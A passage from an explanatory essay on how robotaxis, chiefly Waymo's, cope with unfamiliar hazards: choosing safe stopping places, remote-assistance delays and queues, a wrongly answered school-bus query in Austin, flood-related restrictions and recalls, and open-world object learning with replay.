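Stopping can also leave a car in the path of danger. In November 2026 a Waymo car halted on light-rail tracks in San Diego just as the crossing gates came down, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, a Bosnian report that draws on local television. Two passengers got out, and the empty car then reversed through the lowered gate, which was clearly better than staying on the tracks. No one was hurt, and the transit agency is investigating why the car had stopped there.

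Choosing a safe place to stop requires a fairly good world model. A car needs to distinguish a shoulder from a railway crossing and a parking space from the entrance to a fire station, even though it may be stopping because its perception has failed. The drone planner FORTRESS reduces this difficulty by finding refuges while perception is still working. A car could likewise keep an updated list of places to pull over, although some roads have none.

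### Asking a person

Remote assistance is meant to supply the judgement that the software lacks. Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its helpers neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. A car sends a question, a helper answers, and the driving software can use or reject the answer. In February 2026 about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

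The connection itself is quick. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to helpers in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A car at 100 km/h travels about 4 and 7 metres in those times. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven companies, found average delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 at May Mobility. The report cites research in which 300 milliseconds made remote driving dangerous, but it found no established limit for remote advice.

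The delay in the connection probably matters less than the time a person needs to understand the scene, and both matter less than a queue. A simple calculation shows how a queue forms. A waiting car sends no further questions, so if every helper is constantly busy:

average wait = (number of cars / answers per minute) − minutes of driving between questions

As an invented example, suppose 800 cars are in a blackout and 70 helpers each take 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 140 questions a minute. If each car asks a question after every two minutes of driving, the average wait is 800 / 140 − 2, or about 3.7 minutes. If each car drives for 20 minutes between questions, the cars ask only about 39 questions a minute and hardly any queue forms. The real capacity would be lower, because the same helpers also serve other cities.

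Since the outage, Waymo has gained the ability to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions about dark signals. A sudden rise in such questions now also triggers an internal alert. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo told a city hearing it had improved staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added. These changes should help in the next blackout but would help less in an earthquake that raised a dozen unfamiliar questions at once.

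Outsiders cannot do the calculation with real numbers, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars need help. Smith adds that if the power cut had also knocked out the wireless networks, the cars would have had no remote help. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often pull off the road when the connection is lost or slow, which again raises the problem of where to stop.

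### A wrong answer in Austin

A quick answer can still be wrong. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin at about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026. In clear weather, a school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.

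Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and a helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash. Five of the six vehicles that illegally passed the bus had human drivers. This hardly excuses the Waymo car, but it does show that the software was not uniquely bad.

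The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Markey's office asks whether the helper had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated information. A slow connection seems an unlikely cause because the bus and the Waymo car were both stationary and the helper was in the United States. The wording of the question put to the helper may have contributed. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" did not show which the helper was denying.

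The companies assured Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But a car asks for help when its own perception is uncertain, which is when it has least basis for rejecting the answer. It could still weigh the answer against the evidence that made it stop. Suppose the software gives a 95% probability that a school bus has active signals, and that helpers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives:

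odds that the signals are active = (95 / 5) × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.39 to 1

The probability that children may be crossing is still about 28%. A second "No" from a helper who makes errors independently would reduce it to about 0.8%. With these numbers, the car should wait for the second answer, because a short delay behind a school bus does very little harm. The same rule at a dark intersection would double the number of questions during a blackout, so developers need different rules for different hazards.

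### Staying out of trouble

Developers can also narrow the ODD so that the car seldom meets the hazard. Waymo did this after an empty car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. In its 6 May recall report to NHTSA, Waymo states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car away in San Antonio, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*, which dates the incident to 21 April.

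The perception system had given a warning, but slowing down was not enough. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving at more of the times and places where they might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. A letter from NHTSA (2026) confirms that the permanent remedy was still under development.

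Narrowing the ODD can make dangerous encounters rarer. Suppose cars meet impassable water once per 10 million miles and drive into it half the time. If a restriction prevents 90% of these encounters, the rate of driving into floods falls from once per 20 million miles to once per 200 million. Engineers can also easily check that a car stayed off a closed road. The 90% figure is harder to justify because it depends on predicting floods.

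That prediction failed a month later. On 20 May, storms flooded streets in Atlanta and cars got stuck. Waymo told AJC (2026) that the flooding came before any flash flood advisory, and that such advisories were only one of its inputs. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the company then paused service in five cities. Waymo did not answer AJC's question about how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a broken water main.

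The main weakness of such limits is that the excluded hazard may be impossible to observe directly in advance. Waymo wanted to exclude deep water, but a control centre can observe only indirect signs of it, such as rainfall, official alerts and a map of low-lying roads. A broken water main could flood a road on a dry day, when every weather rule is satisfied. The car would then have to detect the water to recognise that it had left its ODD, and by then it would already be outside. It would also need a way out, but one passenger in Atlanta told AJC that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety at a flooded church.

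A stricter rule causes the opposite error. In early May, after the interim remedy, a Waymo car blocked a lane in central Austin, apparently because of water on the road. FOX 7 Austin reports that human drivers in the next lane got through easily. Stopping may have been right if the car's software couldn't judge the depth, but other drivers had to go around it.

Restrictions work best for hazards that are forecast, require a permit or stay in one place. They can fail even for planned roadworks, as when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes after the company had limited their freeway use. For deer and fallen sofas, developers can only restrict the car to roads where it can slow and stop relatively safely, which limits the harm from an encounter but not its likelihood.

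### Learning the new object

Without learning, the hundredth deer is as unfamiliar to the car as the first. Open-world learning turns unknown objects into known classes through a repeated loop:

1. Detect: the system marks an object as unknown and saves its image and features.
2. Group: a program gathers saved objects with similar features. Fifty deer may form a group, while a single sofa remains alone.
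3. Label: a person names the group or discards it. Some groups will contain only shadows and reflections.
4. Update: developers add the class and retrain the network.

Each step depends on the one before. If the network gives dogs almost the same features as cats, as Li and colleagues' network did, the grouping program will receive few dogs marked as unknown and cannot easily separate them from cats wrongly marked as unknown.

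The update can also cause forgetting. Gradient descent changes the same weights that recognise cyclists, and pictures of deer do nothing to hold those weights in place. A common remedy, called replay, keeps some old examples in the training:

total loss = loss on the new class + λ × loss on stored examples of the old classes

A larger λ protects old knowledge but slows learning of the new class. Even slight forgetting can outweigh the benefit of learning that class. Suppose a car meets 10,000 pedestrians for every deer, and an update raises its detection rate for deer from 0% to 80% but lowers its rate for pedestrians from 99.0% to 98.9%. For every 10,000 pedestrians, the car then detects an average of 0.8 more deer and misses ten more people.

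In 2021, K. J. Joseph and colleagues turned the loop into a standard test called open-world object detection. A detector learns 20 of the 80 classes in the COCO photographs, has to mark other objects as unknown, and then receives labels for 20 more classes at a time. Their detector, ORE, used replay to limit forgetting. Finding the unknown objects proved harder, and in the first stage ORE found only about 5% of them. PROB, a detector from 2023, found about 19%.

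Detectors from 2025 that build on vision-language models find considerably more unknown objects. Their scores are harder to interpret, because the model may already have learned those objects from captioned web pictures. Earlier knowledge of deer is useful for a car, but the scores don't show how the detector would respond to an object that is also absent from the web.

Updating a system can affect how well it recognizes familiar objects. Training the *M4World* detector on tree-hauling trucks barely changed its accuracy on ordinary objects, but training on outside pictures made some of van den Bergh and colleagues' networks reject familiar ones.

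DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which began in 2019, studied how a system can keep acting well after its world changes. Evaluators altered games and simulations in ways the competing teams did not know in advance. One team's program, HYDRA, had to balance a pole on a cart. To adapt, it compared the motion with its model's prediction, then searched for a change to the model, such as stronger gravity, that would explain the difference. This works quickly in a world with a handful of physical constants, but many more things could change on a street.

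### Why learning in service is hard to assure

Every software release weakens the evidence from earlier tests and driving, and a car that learned while in service would weaken it continually. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars learned separately, the company would soon have 4,488 different systems, each with very few miles of driving as evidence. Sharing one update across the fleet avoids this but spreads any mistake to every car. Engineers wrote and tested the release that preceded the school-bus recall, and an automatic update would have had less scrutiny.

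Developers can keep most of the benefit by letting cars collect and group unknown objects in service, while people label them and test the new network before release. This process takes weeks instead of minutes, so the car still needs another way to respond to the first deer it meets. Robotaxi companies already do something similar when they repair failures one at a time, but here the cars would find some of the cases themselves.

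Some updates could safely go out sooner. Jha and colleagues' "ghosts" can only reduce the number of actions that count as safe, and developers could put the same limit on newly learned classes. A car that has just learned about deer could then slow down near one, but not pass it more closely than it would pass an unknown object. A mistaken lesson would mostly cause unnecessary slowing, which is dangerous too, but much less so than failing to brake. An update that makes the car less cautious, such as teaching it that plastic bags are harmless, needs as much evidence as the original system did. If the network mistakes a crouching child in a white coat for a bag, that update has made the car more dangerous.
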